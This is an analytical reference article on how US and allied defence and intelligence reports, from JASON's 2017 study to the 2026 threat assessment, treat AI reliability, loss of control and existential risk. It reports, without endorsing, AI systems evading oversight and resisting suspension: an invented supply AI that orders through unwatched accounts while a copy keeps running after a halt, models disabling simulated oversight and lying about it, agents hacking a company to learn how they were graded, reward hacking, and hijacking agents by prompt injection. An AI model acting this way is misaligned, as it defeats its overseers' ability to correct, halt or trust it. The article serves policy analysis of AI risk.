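# AI safety concerns in government defence and intelligence reports

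## The reports and the safety concerns at issue

Government defence and intelligence reports on artificial intelligence (AI) are public documents in which states describe how AI could strengthen or threaten their security. Governments have published them since the mid-2010s as threat assessments, scientific studies, forecasts and strategies. Most are American, but some come from Britain, allied states and international bodies.

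Over the same years, researchers in the field of AI safety have studied how advanced AI could cause severe harm. Some argue that people could lose control of the technology, which could result in human extinction. The argument has since reached a wide public. In September 2026, *AI industry debate* in The Korea Times reported a warning from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, about swarms of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). He said such a swarm might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies put more work into safeguards.

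It is harder than it sounds to establish whether official documents take up this argument, and whether they do more than name it, partly because several quite different worries have similar names.

### Four concerns and one supply system

Suppose an army puts an AI system in charge of supplying a division. The system forecasts each unit's need for fuel, ammunition and spare parts, places the orders and routes the convoys. A staff officer can change or halt anything it does.

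Misuse is when a person uses AI as a tool to do harm. For example, a disloyal clerk could ask the system which three convoys would stop the division soonest if they never arrived, and sell the answer.

Now suppose everyone is loyal, but the system was trained on data from summer exercises. In January it orders too little diesel, and a battalion runs out of fuel on the road. This is a reliability failure because the system did its assigned job badly but was not pursuing a different goal.

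Loss of control looks different. The developers trained the system to keep recorded shortages low. Officers' corrections sometimes cause shortages, and the system starts to place orders through accounts that the officers do not watch. Headquarters suspends it, and a copy on a depot server carries on ordering. The system now acts outside human control and people cannot readily regain it. It is also misaligned, meaning that it does not pursue what its developers and users intend. (None of this requires the software to be conscious. An "aim" here is a pattern in what a system does.)

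Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. The supply system in this example is far from posing such a risk. That would take far more capable systems running arsenals, power grids and factories in many countries, with nobody able to regain control of them. Existential risk also describes how bad an outcome is, whereas the other three terms describe how harm comes about. A government can therefore worry about extinction from a pathogen that terrorists design with AI without worrying about loss of control.

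Real cases can fall into more than one of these categories. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, describes attacks in which someone hides instructions in a website or database to hijack an AI agent that reads them. A supplier who did this to the army's system with a doctored invoice would be misusing the system by exploiting its unreliability.

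The term "loss of control" is also ambiguous. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) reviewed definitions of it for Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and found no agreement. One policy plan reserves the term for a system so capable that it "escapes all human efforts to contain its impact". A bill before the US Senate would apply it to a system that merely acts contrary to its instructions. In defence writing, the term has older meanings: an enemy seizing a nuclear weapon, a leak of information, or a mishap in air combat. Searching for it in a defence ministry's publications will therefore return many pages unrelated to AI safety.

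Stix and colleagues suggest three degrees: deviation, which causes some harm but is easy to contain; bounded loss of control, which is very damaging and hard to contain; and strict loss of control, which is permanent and as severe as extinction. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes a chatbot that gets round one of its safety rules as technically a loss of control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) likewise holds that people can lose some control to AI far below superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. This report uses a narrower meaning, which includes the depot copy that goes on ordering but not the rude chatbot.

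### The argument for loss of control

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out a leading version of the argument, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, before attacking it. Carlsmith's version has six premises and looks ahead to 2070. The part that concerns control comes down to four claims:

1. Developers will be able to build AI systems that plan and act well enough to defeat attempts to stop them.
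2. It is hard to specify what such a system should aim at, and hard to verify what aim it has acquired in training.
3. Companies and states will have strong incentives to deploy the systems anyway.
4. A system with the wrong aim will be hard to correct, because correction gets in the way of the aim.

On the first claim, Bengio and colleagues list the abilities a system would need, including hiding its behaviour from overseers, carrying out long plans and evading efforts to regain control. In February 2026 they judged that existing systems showed early signs of these abilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. That judgement predates an incident in July 2026, when hundreds of agents built by OpenAI got access to the internet during a test and hacked another company, Hugging Face. According to Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control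 incidents*, the agents did this to find out how the test was grading them.

Good small-scale evidence supports the second claim. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, without making more of the answers correct. In another, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old spot instead of to the coin. Verification is also getting harder, since leading models now regularly detect when someone is testing them.

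In the third claim, defence ministries are participants. Bengio and colleagues name economic incentives, strategic pressure and the expectation that early adopters will gain a lasting advantage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) goes further and predicts that states seeking international influence will probably be behind the most powerful systems. An army that fears its rival's supply system has a reason to field its own before testing is finished.

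The last claim depends on instrumental convergence, the idea that some things, such as resources and continued operation, help with almost any goal. A supply system cannot fill orders while it is suspended, so avoiding suspension helps with whatever goal the orders serve.

Carlsmith needs two more premises to conclude that AI poses an existential risk. The first is that the problem grows until humanity as a whole has lost its power, and the second is that this would be an existential catastrophe. One can accept all four claims above without accepting either premise.

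### The sceptical reply

Thorstad objects that the argument moves between claims of very different strength. Power may help an agent reach many goals, but it does not follow that the agent will pursue power, because agents have more than one goal. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he still would not rob a bank because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Even an agent that does pursue power need not go so far as to permanently disempower humanity. The argument requires the claim that agents will go that far, but Thorstad finds that its defenders mostly argue for the weaker claims.

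Thorstad makes a similar point about misalignment. A system that valued green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned, but this would be no cause for worry. The known examples of training gone wrong are mostly small, and many involve very simple systems, but modern language models understand instructions in context. Thorstad told OpenAI's GPT-4o that its sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

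That exchange shows that a model can recognise a monstrous plan when a user describes one, but it is weaker evidence about what a system does when it has tools and a target. Bengio and colleagues report laboratory tests in which models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about what they had done. The instruction came close to asking for this behaviour, so those tests do not establish the strong claim either.

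A second group of sceptics focuses more on how technology spreads than on what AI systems aim at. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in Knight Columbia's *AI as Normal Technology* that governments should reduce uncertainty and build resilience, and that drastic measures premised on uncontrollable superintelligence would make things worse. In slides of the same title, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to take decades. If he is right, the army has time to find the faults in its supply system before depending on it. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects both the prediction of slow spread and the idea that controlling AI systems is enough if they remain misaligned.

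Neither side has proved its case. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), which is sympathetic to the worry, concedes that no satisfactory formal argument yet shows that agents converge on power as a goal. It adds that Thorstad has shown that the claim lacks support, not that it is false. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), which defends the power-seeking argument, calls it "credible" but not established. Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence in 2023, found it hard to be extremely confident either that misaligned AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. A government report can therefore reasonably decline to endorse the argument, but readers can fairly expect a sceptical report to say which step it rejects and why.

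### Who writes the documents, and for whom

| Kind of document | Who writes it | For whom | Does it state a government's own judgement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory study | Outside scientists or experts, at a government's request | The department that asked | No, and the department may ignore it |
| Threat assessment | An intelligence body | Legislators, policymakers, the public | Yes, about dangers; it does not set policy |
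| Long-range forecast | Government analysts, often with outside help | Planners | Only in part; it usually sketches several futures |
| Commissioned study | A company, think tank or university under contract | The department that pays | No, unless the department adopts it |
| Commission report | Appointed members, or legislators on a committee | The legislature and the government | No; the government may accept or reject it |
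| Strategy or directive | A ministry or a head of government | Officials and armed forces | Yes, as policy; a directive also binds them |

The last column is the easiest to get wrong. JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government, studied AI in 2017, but its conclusions were not the Pentagon's. The *International AI Safety Report* does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it, according to its disclaimer, even though more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated its advisory panel and the British Crown owns the copyright.

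A threat assessment is the official judgement of an institution, not of the person who presents it. In *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, Gabbard (2026), the US Director of National Intelligence, told senators that she was conveying the intelligence community's assessment, "not my personal views or opinions". The Annual Threat Assessment (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026) mainly covers dangers of the coming year, so it could omit a catastrophe that might arrive in the 2030s only because that is too far off.

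### "Likely", "high confidence" and the classified version

Intelligence analysts often have to write about things nobody can know. *Words of Estimative Probability*, a classic essay on the CIA's website, gives the example of a briefer who must say whether a country will lengthen the runways at an airfield, when the country itself may not have decided. If he calls it "possible", he means only that it is neither certain nor impossible, whereas "probably" commits him to a degree of likelihood. Similarly, a warning that AI "could" escape human control does not estimate how likely that is.

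American agencies have fixed what the stronger words mean. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, lays down this scale:

| Wording | Chance |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
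| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

The Korea Times reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at 10 per cent. Under this scale, an American intelligence analyst who agreed with that estimate would have to write "very unlikely". The directive also tells analysts to examine alternatives where an improbable event could have a large impact, so they should not leave out a danger just because its probability is low. The directive applies only to intelligence agencies, so advisory studies and commission reports use "likely" in its ordinary sense.

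"High confidence" describes the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind a judgement, not the probability of the event. An analyst can have high confidence that something is unlikely, although the directive forbids putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. The directive never defined the confidence levels, and a research note from the National Intelligence University found that agencies use them inconsistently as a result.

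The U.S. Code's provisions on national intelligence strategy and annual threat reports require the Director of National Intelligence to submit the annual report in unclassified form, with a classified annex allowed only to protect intelligence sources and methods. Officials can discuss such material with legislators in a closed hearing, so the public report can understate what they think. OODA Loop's *Why Restraint Defines the 2026 Threat Assessment* notes that critics complain every year that the public text is too vague or too cautious. But secrecy can explain only some omissions, because much of the case for loss of control rests on published research. That research has no sources and methods to protect, so the statute gives no ground for moving it into an annex.

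### A yardstick

To compare such different documents, this reference sorts their treatment of each concern into four levels. A concern is absent, or the document mentions it, assesses it or acts on it. To mention a concern is to name it. To assess it is to judge its likelihood, mechanism or timing. To act on it is to attach a duty, a test or a budget. Three invented sentences about the army's supply system show the difference:

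- "Autonomous supply systems raise important questions of human control." This mentions loss of control. It would be just as true if the danger were trivial.
- "Supply systems are unlikely to evade suspension before 2030, because they cannot yet hide orders from auditors." This assesses it. The judgement is reassuring, but it has a likelihood, a date and a reason, and later events can prove it wrong.
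- "No supply system enters service until testers confirm that it cannot restart itself after an officer halts it." This acts on it, with a test that a system can fail.

Existential risk is absent from all three. A document also need not reach the levels in order, since a directive can impose a test without estimating the danger, and a threat assessment can estimate a danger that its writers have no power to address.

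The scale is this reference's own, and no government grades its documents this way. It measures only what a text contains, so it cannot measure what officials believe or what they have written in secret documents.

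## Scientific advisory studies for defence departments

Outside scientists can tell a defence department things its own officials would find awkward. In JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), a study for the Pentagon's research office, the scientists reported that a popular fear about AI was groundless and that a technology the department was eager to buy did not yet deserve trust.

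The office had asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI). In the statement of work, officials complained that existing robots cope badly outside well-specified settings, and they wanted a science of general machine intelligence to fix this. They put four questions to JASON. Three were about whether researchers had yet made the advances that general intelligence would need. The fourth concerned an open letter of January 2015, whose signatories included the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. Here the officials raised the question of control in a mild form, asking whether people could trust AI agents with enough built-in control "to ensure that these systems do what we want them to do".

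### AI on one side, AGI on the other

JASON's whole argument depends on the distinction between AI and AGI. The group defined AI loosely as machines doing tasks that people do with their brains, usually one kind of task at a time. AGI was a small research area within AI, whose researchers hoped to build machines that could perform any intellectual task a person can and sustain long-term goals.

Hawking had told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", and Musk had called AI "our biggest existential threat". JASON responded that such predictions concern AGI, whereas the progress had been in deep learning, in which a network of many layers learns from large sets of examples. Deep learning systems could already recognise faces and some kinds of speech better than people could, but JASON expected deep learning to affect AGI only modestly and saw "no present signs of any corresponding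 revolution in AGI".

JASON also did not think that weapons were bringing AGI closer. It described a South Korean sentry robot that demands a password and can shoot anyone who gives the wrong one, and called such systems "not even a small step" towards machines that set their own goals. It complained that the word "autonomy" covers both free will and the ability to follow a complicated set of rules, and said the Pentagon's talk of "autonomous weapons" had probably added to the public's confusion.

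In 1997 a *New York Times* article predicted that a computer victory at the board game Go would be a sign of real intelligence. Google's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 using neural networks, a massive search through possible moves and practice guided by a score. JASON saw no breakthrough in general cognition in that win, just as there had been none when a computer won at chess.

The scientists concluded that claims that AI poses an existential threat seem "at best uninformed" to most computer scientists. They also found that AGI is "at most a small part of AI's relevance to the DoD mission", and advised the Pentagon to keep its spending on AGI research modest.

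In the same finding, however, JASON conceded that the boundary between AI and AGI "keeps being shifted by AI successes, and will continue to be". Elsewhere JASON discussed a street scene with an accordion player and asked whether a passer-by would put money in the player's tip bag. No machine of the time could discuss that question, but JASON thought deep learning might manage it, given enough data about human behaviour. If so, a revolution in deep learning might also be the revolution in AGI, which is roughly how today's general-purpose models came about.

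### What JASON did worry about

JASON was much more concerned about AI that already worked. It judged deep learning weak on all of what it called the "ilities", the qualities engineers want from any serious system. These include reliability, maintainability, accountability, verifiability and "debug-ability", as well as low fragility and low "attackability". JASON called this weakness a potential roadblock to military use, especially in lethal systems.

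The JASON scientists borrowed a scheme from the software researcher Mary Shaw, who wrote in 1990 that an engineering field starts as a craft, becomes a commercial trade that works by rules of thumb, and only later rests on science. They put deep learning early in the commercial stage. Software had mostly matured since 1990, but they doubted that deep learning would mature as easily. Programmers can write a network's code to good engineering standards, but nobody chooses or can interpret the millions or billions of numbers, called weights, that the network acquires in training. Two networks trained differently for the same job will have different weights and will probably disagree in rare cases. JASON concluded that a network's response to all possible inputs is "unknowable".

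The best illustration in these studies is a photograph of a panda, which a network identified correctly with 57.7 per cent confidence. Researchers then calculated which tiny changes to the image would push it most directly towards the category "gibbon", and added them at a strength of 0.007. The picture still looks the same to a person, but the network called it a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence.

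Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. A single unit in a network multiplies each input *x* by a weight *w* and adds up the results. Suppose an attacker shifts every input by a tiny amount ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. With *n* inputs and weights of average size *m*, the sum rises by ε × *m* × *n*. An image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels in three colours has 3 million inputs, so changes far too small to see can add up to a large one. (Real networks have many layers and bend the sums along the way, so this is only a rough guide.)

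JASON also imagined a truck convoy in which a soldier drives the first vehicle and the rest follow by themselves. This would work on a highway, but it could fail if a traffic light changed when half the convoy had passed, the driver took a wrong turn and everyone had to reverse, or a truck got a flat tyre. Commercial firms can often accept a system that handles 80 per cent of cases, but an army frequently needs the other 20 per cent too. JASON therefore wanted testers to look for surprises outside the range of expected behaviour, as well as checking that a system meets its requirements.

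### How close this comes to a worry about control

These are all reliability failures. If a doctored photograph causes the army's supply system to classify a ruined bridge as intact, the system sends a convoy the wrong way, but it does not resist when an officer turns the convoy round. The image classifier in the panda example has no goal that correction could obstruct.

Still, JASON's argument that networks are opaque is closely related to concerns about loss of control. If nobody can know how a network will respond to every input, then nobody can know from inspecting it how a planning system built on it will respond to an order to stop. The argument also supports Carlsmith's claim that it is hard to verify what aim a system has acquired in training, though JASON did not develop it that way.

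They also came close in their passage on reinforcement learning. They explained that engineers using this method give the computer a score to maximise, and it learns in a simulated environment which actions raise the score. The passage covers Atari games, at which the method sometimes far outperformed people, but not what happens when the score leaves out something that people care about. An omission of this kind led the army's supply system to work around its officers.

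JASON answered the Pentagon's fourth question, about trust and control, by saying that methods for verifying and validating AI agents were immature and that the department should help turn AI into a true engineering discipline. This answer is sensible but limited. Verification checks a system against its specification, and validation checks whether the specification was the right one, so together they could in principle catch a badly chosen score. But the approach works only if a system behaves in service as it did under test. Panda classifiers behave the same way in both settings, but the leading models that can now tell when someone is testing them might not. Even extensive testing of edge cases can't establish whether a system will behave the same way in service if it can recognise the tests.

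JASON proposed treating a neural network as one component of a larger system, in which other, better-understood components have "supervisory roles". That would limit the damage from the network's errors. It might also limit the damage if the network had the wrong aim, provided that it could not bypass the components supervising it.

### Does a small field mean a small risk?

JASON repeatedly noted how few people and how little money were devoted to AGI research. Along with a lack of recent breakthroughs, this is some evidence that the field is less likely to succeed in the next few years, but it is not evidence about how harmful success would be.

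Even as evidence about timing, the number of specialists in a field is weaker than it looks. JASON wrote that neural networks were "long a backwater of AI" before becoming its hottest subject. The basic ideas were in place by the 1980s, but it took more than 20 years for there to be enough data and fast enough hardware. Judging the prospects of neural networks by counting specialists during that period would have given a badly wrong answer.

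The argument that people could lose control of an AI system depends on the system's capabilities and goals, not on whether its builders belong to a field called AGI.

JASON also relied on a quotation that supports less than they needed. In 2016 the AI100 Study Panel, a group of prominent AI researchers, had found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". The panel was looking ahead to 2030, and wrote that machines with self-sustaining long-term goals did not exist and were unlikely in the near future. Hawking had said that full AI *could* end the human race, but his quoted remark gives no date, so it is compatible with the panel's finding.

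In 2017, the Pentagon wanted JASON's advice on where to spend its basic research money. Whether a field is advancing is a good question for that purpose, and a modest AGI budget was a reasonable recommendation. But the recommendation did not depend on JASON's line about uninformed fears, and the evidence for the recommendation does not support that line.

### What did "most computer scientists" think?

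JASON cited no survey for this claim about numbers, but it had some support in public comments on AI that the White House had invited in 2016. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, collected excerpts in *White House submissions and report on AI safety*. Two of them describe what most researchers or experts believed, though neither includes a count. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main professional society, wrote that most AI researchers doubted the prospects of "superintelligent AI". A specialist group of the Association for Computing Machinery wrote that most experts thought it decades away, if it ever came.

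*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a White House report by the National Science and Technology Council published three months before JASON's, cites a survey on a related question by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. Of the AI researchers who responded, 80 per cent believed that human-level general AI would eventually arrive, and half thought it at least 50 per cent likely by 2040. The Council called these predictions highly uncertain, but they count against the idea that AGI need hardly concern a defence department, because a warship ordered in 2017 could still be in service in 2040.

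These figures concern when advanced AI might arrive, but JASON's sentence was about its danger. A researcher could expect human-level AI by 2040 and think it harmless, or fear it despite thinking it centuries away. The evidence therefore supports JASON's claim that scepticism about superintelligence was widespread, but it doesn't show how many computer scientists thought the fears uninformed.

"Uninformed" is the harder word to defend. In its question to JASON, the Pentagon said that "many leading AI researchers" had expressed concern in the open letter. The panda example comes from a paper whose first author, Ian Goodfellow, had told the White House in 2016 that AI systems would eventually need to understand and share their users' values. He suggested that public funding could help researchers start early instead of reacting to serious problems later. Whatever one thinks of his longer-term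 view, he evidently understood the technology, since JASON trusted his work enough to build a chapter around it.

Journalists stated the claim even more strongly. The headlines of Motherboard's *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity* and ITPro's *US scientists rule out AI as a threat to humanity* go well beyond the JASON study, which found no present signs of a revolution but did not rule one out later. Secrecy News' *Artificial Intelligence "Jolted" by Success* (2017), a newsletter account by Steven Aftergood, gave the verification problem appropriate weight. But it summarised the case against AGI as being about "sentient machines" and a robot revolt, whereas JASON had written about machines with goals, which need not be sentient.

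### The White House takes the fear more seriously

The National Science and Technology Council coordinates science policy across the US government, and its subcommittee on AI had members from the Pentagon, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency. The subcommittee agreed with JASON about the facts. In its report, it described a "broad chasm" between existing AI and general AI, and endorsed the view that general AI was at least decades away.

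The Council described a possible future in which superintelligent machines are beyond human control and people are "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst". It argued that these concerns should have little effect on current policy, because the right near- and medium-term policies were almost exactly the same whether or not the fears were justified. It recommended that the government tackle existing security, privacy and safety problems and fund research on the longer-term ones.

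This is a better argument than JASON's, because if the same action is best either way, nobody has to settle who is right about extinction. Its weak point is the word "almost". In one of the submissions MIRI collected, its researcher Andrew Critch had already named a policy that does depend on who is right. Machine learning researchers tend to build something and see what happens, which is fine for current systems. Critch argued that nobody should approach superintelligent machines that way, and that work should begin on a theory for reasoning about such a machine before anyone switches it on. A government that thought superintelligence impossible would have no reason to fund that work.

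The National Science and Technology Council also discussed control in more detail than JASON's study did. It reproduced a list of problems from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper whose first author was Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic. The examples concern a cleaning robot. If the robot is rewarded for seeing no mess, it might switch off its own vision. It might also knock over a vase because that is quicker than going round it, or try using a wet mop on an electrical socket. JASON's passage on reinforcement learning leaves out the first of these problems, known as reward hacking. The Council wrote that practitioners should not deploy a system unless they can be justifiably confident that it is safe and controllable.

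Finally, the Council recommended that its subcommittee track milestones towards general AI and report regularly to senior officials. It had asked researchers how a government might notice general AI approaching, and they suggested three kinds of milestone. The first was a system that manages broad, unstructured jobs, such as all the housework a person can do. The second was a single method that replaces several separate ones. The third was progress on specific obstacles, above all "transfer learning", where a model trained to translate English into Spanish could quickly learn to translate Chinese into French. President Obama took a similar line in an interview with *Wired*. According to MIRI, he had told his national security team to worry more about near-term dangers, but saw "some prudence" in watching for signs of general intelligence.

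JASON described transfer learning as already standard practice in computer vision, where engineers retrain part of an existing network on a small set of new images. This is far narrower than what the White House's researchers had in mind, but it suggests that one of the warning signs was worth examining in 2017.

### The Defense Science Board wants more autonomy, sooner

The Defense Science Board, another body of outside advisers to the Pentagon, started its studies of autonomy from a different question, asking why the department was not using more of it. The covering memo to *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) states that the value of autonomous systems lies in extending what people can do, without directly replacing them. In *Task Force on the Role of Autonomy in the DoD Systems*, the study's co-chairs, Murphy and Shields (2012), write that their instructions included looking for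 missed opportunities and for "more aggressive application of autonomy".

By 2016, when the Defense Science Board published its *Summer Study on Autonomy*, the tone had become urgent. The study argued that autonomy had reached a "tipping point" in value, that rivals could buy the same technology on the open market, and that the Pentagon had to speed up to stay ahead of them. The same pressure appears in the third claim of Carlsmith's argument about AI risk, that states will have strong incentives to deploy these systems despite the risks, but the board treated the incentive as a reason to hurry.

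The Board saw "potential perils" and thought that adoption would depend on trust. Designers had to make a system trustworthy, and people had to be able to tell, once it was in the field, whether it was still working within its "envelope of competence", and to act if it was not. This adds monitoring and intervention in the field to JASON's emphasis on verification and testing. In the army's supply system, the Board's requirement would deal with the diesel shortage, but it would deal with the copy on the depot server only if the officer's "appropriate action" still worked on a system that had found a way round it.

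The Federation of American Scientists' *Autonomous Military Technology at a "Tipping Point"* noted that the Board did not consider catastrophic failure modes in any depth. Another Board study from 2016, on unmanned undersea vehicles, observed in a passage quoted by Secrecy News that a vehicle able to communicate periodically needs less from its autonomous subsystem and carries less of the associated risk.

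### How far the studies went

Advisers cannot impose a duty or a budget, so an advisory study can at most propose that someone act on a concern.

| Study | Reliability failure | Loss of control | Existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Science and Technology Council, 2016 | Assessed; action proposed | Assessed; research and monitoring proposed | Assessed, as the worst outcome of lost control |
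| Defense Science Board, 2016 | Assessed; action proposed | Mentioned, as a need to be able to step in | No catastrophic failure examined in depth, according to the Federation of American Scientists |
| JASON, 2017 | Assessed; action proposed | Assessed briefly, mostly by denying that machines with their own goals were near | Assessed and dismissed |

JASON's scientists spent only about a page on existential risk and were disparaging about it, so including them under that heading may seem generous. However, they gave reasons for their view and used a rough timescale from the AI100 panel, so later events could prove them wrong. The White House's monitoring proposal comes closest to action because it assigned a task to a named subcommittee. The subcommittee was to watch for general AI, but the proposal did not require anyone to check whether people could control it.

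A study can also exclude general AI from its scope. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2019), a research centre that works for the Pentagon, states in its slides that its AI study will cover "Narrow AI not General AI". That may keep the study manageable, but it leaves the risk from general AI unexamined, which is not the same as finding that the risk is small.

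## Annual intelligence threat assessments

JASON wrote about AI at the Pentagon's request, whereas the American intelligence agencies must report to Congress on threats every year. Comparing their annual reports shows when they began to worry about AI and what about it worried them.

US intelligence agencies called this report the Worldwide Threat Assessment in the 2010s and now call it the Annual Threat Assessment. The National Intelligence Council, part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, prepares it with the other agencies. This takes months, according to *What Happened at the Trump Administration’s Annual Threat Assessment Hearing?*, an account by the Washington think tank CSIS. The Director and four other agency heads then testify to the intelligence committees of the Senate and the House. The report and the Director's remarks are usually both public, and in 2026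 they differed on the control of AI.

### Better tools for rivals

In 2018 the agencies still saw AI partly as an advantage. They wrote that existing machine learning "could enable high degrees of automation" in laborious work such as studying satellite images and defending networks, according to C4ISRNET's *How artificial intelligence went from an advantage to a worldwide threat*. They wanted to use this automation themselves. A year earlier Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, a senior Pentagon intelligence official, had said that the military now had a greater shortage of capacity to process the data it collected than of platforms to collect it.

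US intelligence agencies worried about what adversaries would do with AI. Digital Watch's *AI featured in the annual threat assessment of the US intelligence community* describes a report that Director Daniel Coats presented, apparently the 2018 one. The agencies listed AI among several technologies that could disrupt labour markets and would probably outpace regulation. They also expected new technologies to help adversaries build weapons that could "strike farther, faster, and harder".

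In January 2019 the US intelligence agencies judged that a global race was "likely to accelerate the development of highly capable, application-specific AI systems". The sentence appears as a caption in NDU Press' *2019 DNI Worldwide Threat Assessment* (2019). Because the systems are "application-specific", they count as AI rather than AGI under JASON's distinction. Carlsmith's argument also involves competitive pressure, but the agencies' sentence covers only how fast the systems would arrive.

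CDO Magazine (2024) summarised the 2024 report as a warning about AI's unintended consequences, but the examples are deepfakes, misinformation and AI-generated viruses. These are misuse rather than misalignment, because somebody usually intends the harm, even if the AI company does not. A person who fakes a video of a minister, for example, wants voters to believe it, and the software that makes the video is working properly.

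The agencies did assess misuse properly that year, identifying who was likely to misuse AI and roughly when. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), which compares three editions, quotes their judgement that governments were "likely to exploit new and more intrusive technologies", including generative AI, for repression across borders "during the next several years". At the hearing, CIA director William Burns added that threat actors in the Arabian Peninsula had used AI to make videos meant to inspire lone attackers. Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, said Russia was using AI tools in its influence operations over Ukraine.

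The agencies also repeated an older complaint in 2024. Taylor (2024), in *Threat of Novel Tech Featured in Annual US Intelligence Report*, quotes them as saying that AI and biotechnology were spreading too fast for companies and governments to shape norms easily. These norms concerned civil liberties, privacy and ethics rather than the ability to switch the systems off.

In 2025, according to Defense One, the agencies noted Russian deepfakes without explaining Russia's aims or the harm the deepfakes did. The agencies focused more on Russia's use of AI on the battlefield, especially against drones, and on China's national strategy to become the most influential AI power by 2030.

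### The March 2026 report

The U.S. Intelligence Community gave AI its own section in its 2026 annual threat assessment, next to quantum computing in a short chapter on technology. The section takes up about one of the report's more than 30 pages. Most of the sentences Defense One quotes from the report are about rivalry and war. The agencies called AI a "defining technology for the 21st century" and China the most capable competitor in AI. They also wrote that AI had influenced targeting and sped up decisions in recent conflicts, which they considered a significant shift in the nature of warfare.

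Klippenstein (2026), in *Is the AI Apocalypse for Real?*, quotes two other sentences about control. In one, the agencies wrote that "it is essential to make sure that humans maintain control of the machines" and of how AI is used. In the other, they wrote that certain applications carry risks and require "careful human engineering to appropriately mitigate risk of AI autonomy" before broad deployment.

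Defense One took the second sentence as a warning about applications of autonomy in warfare, and so did the Finnish news site Verkkouutiset in *USA:n tiedustelun uhka-arvio nostaa tekoälyn suurimmaksi uhaksi* (2026). If they are right, the agencies may have been thinking of an autonomous drone that fires on the wrong vehicle, which is a reliability failure, or of one that carries on after its operators recall it. "Risk of AI autonomy" covers both, but engineers would need different fixes for them.

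The same sentence resembles a condition on deployment, because the engineering has to come first. But it falls short of acting on the concern, because nobody in particular has to do the engineering and there is no test that would show whether they had done it well enough.

### What the Director said aloud

Gabbard used stronger language when she presented the report to the Senate on 18 March. She said it would be critical for people to remain in control of how AI is used and of "machines that may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people".

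Gabbard's version suggests that the machines themselves may be the threat, whereas the written report describes them as something people need to keep under control. Her version is the closest that any of these assessments, or the testimony about them, comes to describing loss of control as AI safety researchers understand it.

The phrase was already in Gabbard's prepared remarks, which her office published the same day as ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026). *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI* (Gabbard, 2026) shows that she repeated it almost word for word to the House committee the next day.

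Other wording did change between the versions. The prepared text contains the odd claim that adopting AI at scale poses risks "even if China does completely overtake the U.S.", which may be missing a "not". With or without the "not", the risks would not depend on which country wins. Gabbard left out the clause about China in both hearings, but she changed "risks" to "serious risks".

It is less clear what she meant by the machines. The words fit the army's supply system better than Chinese autonomous weapons, though she might have meant the weapons, since she discussed China's strength in AI around the same point. The copy on the depot server is a machine acting autonomously against its owners' interests, and the remedy would be for them to regain control of it. A Chinese drone that attacks an American ship on Chinese orders is under human control, and Washington could not "ensure" control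 over it in any case.

According to the prepared remarks, people need to stay in control because AI lets machines simulate "human learning comprehension, problem solving, creativity, and autonomy". These abilities go beyond the "application-specific" systems of 2019. They explain why a machine might be able to act alone, but not why it would act against its owners or why its owners would be unable to stop it. Thorstad and Carlsmith disagree about those last two steps.

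### No likelihood, mechanism or date

Gabbard gave more specific forecasts on other subjects. She said that the number of missiles threatening the United States would grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. She also said that Latin America and the Caribbean would "almost certainly" see hotspots of volatility in the coming year, which means a chance of at least 95 per cent on the agencies' scale.

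She also treated the misuse of AI more fully than its control. AI will "likely" accelerate cyber threats, she said, and she gave an example from August 2025, when attackers used an AI tool to extort governments, health services, emergency services and religious institutions by threatening their data. (Defense One called the operation "China-run", but Gabbard named no country in either hearing.)

By contrast, she said only that the machines "may" threaten American interests, and "may" is not on that scale. She gave no date or example. She also didn't introduce the warning with "the IC assesses", her usual phrase for the intelligence community's judgements, although in the Senate she used it for the sentence just before, on how fast AI is advancing.

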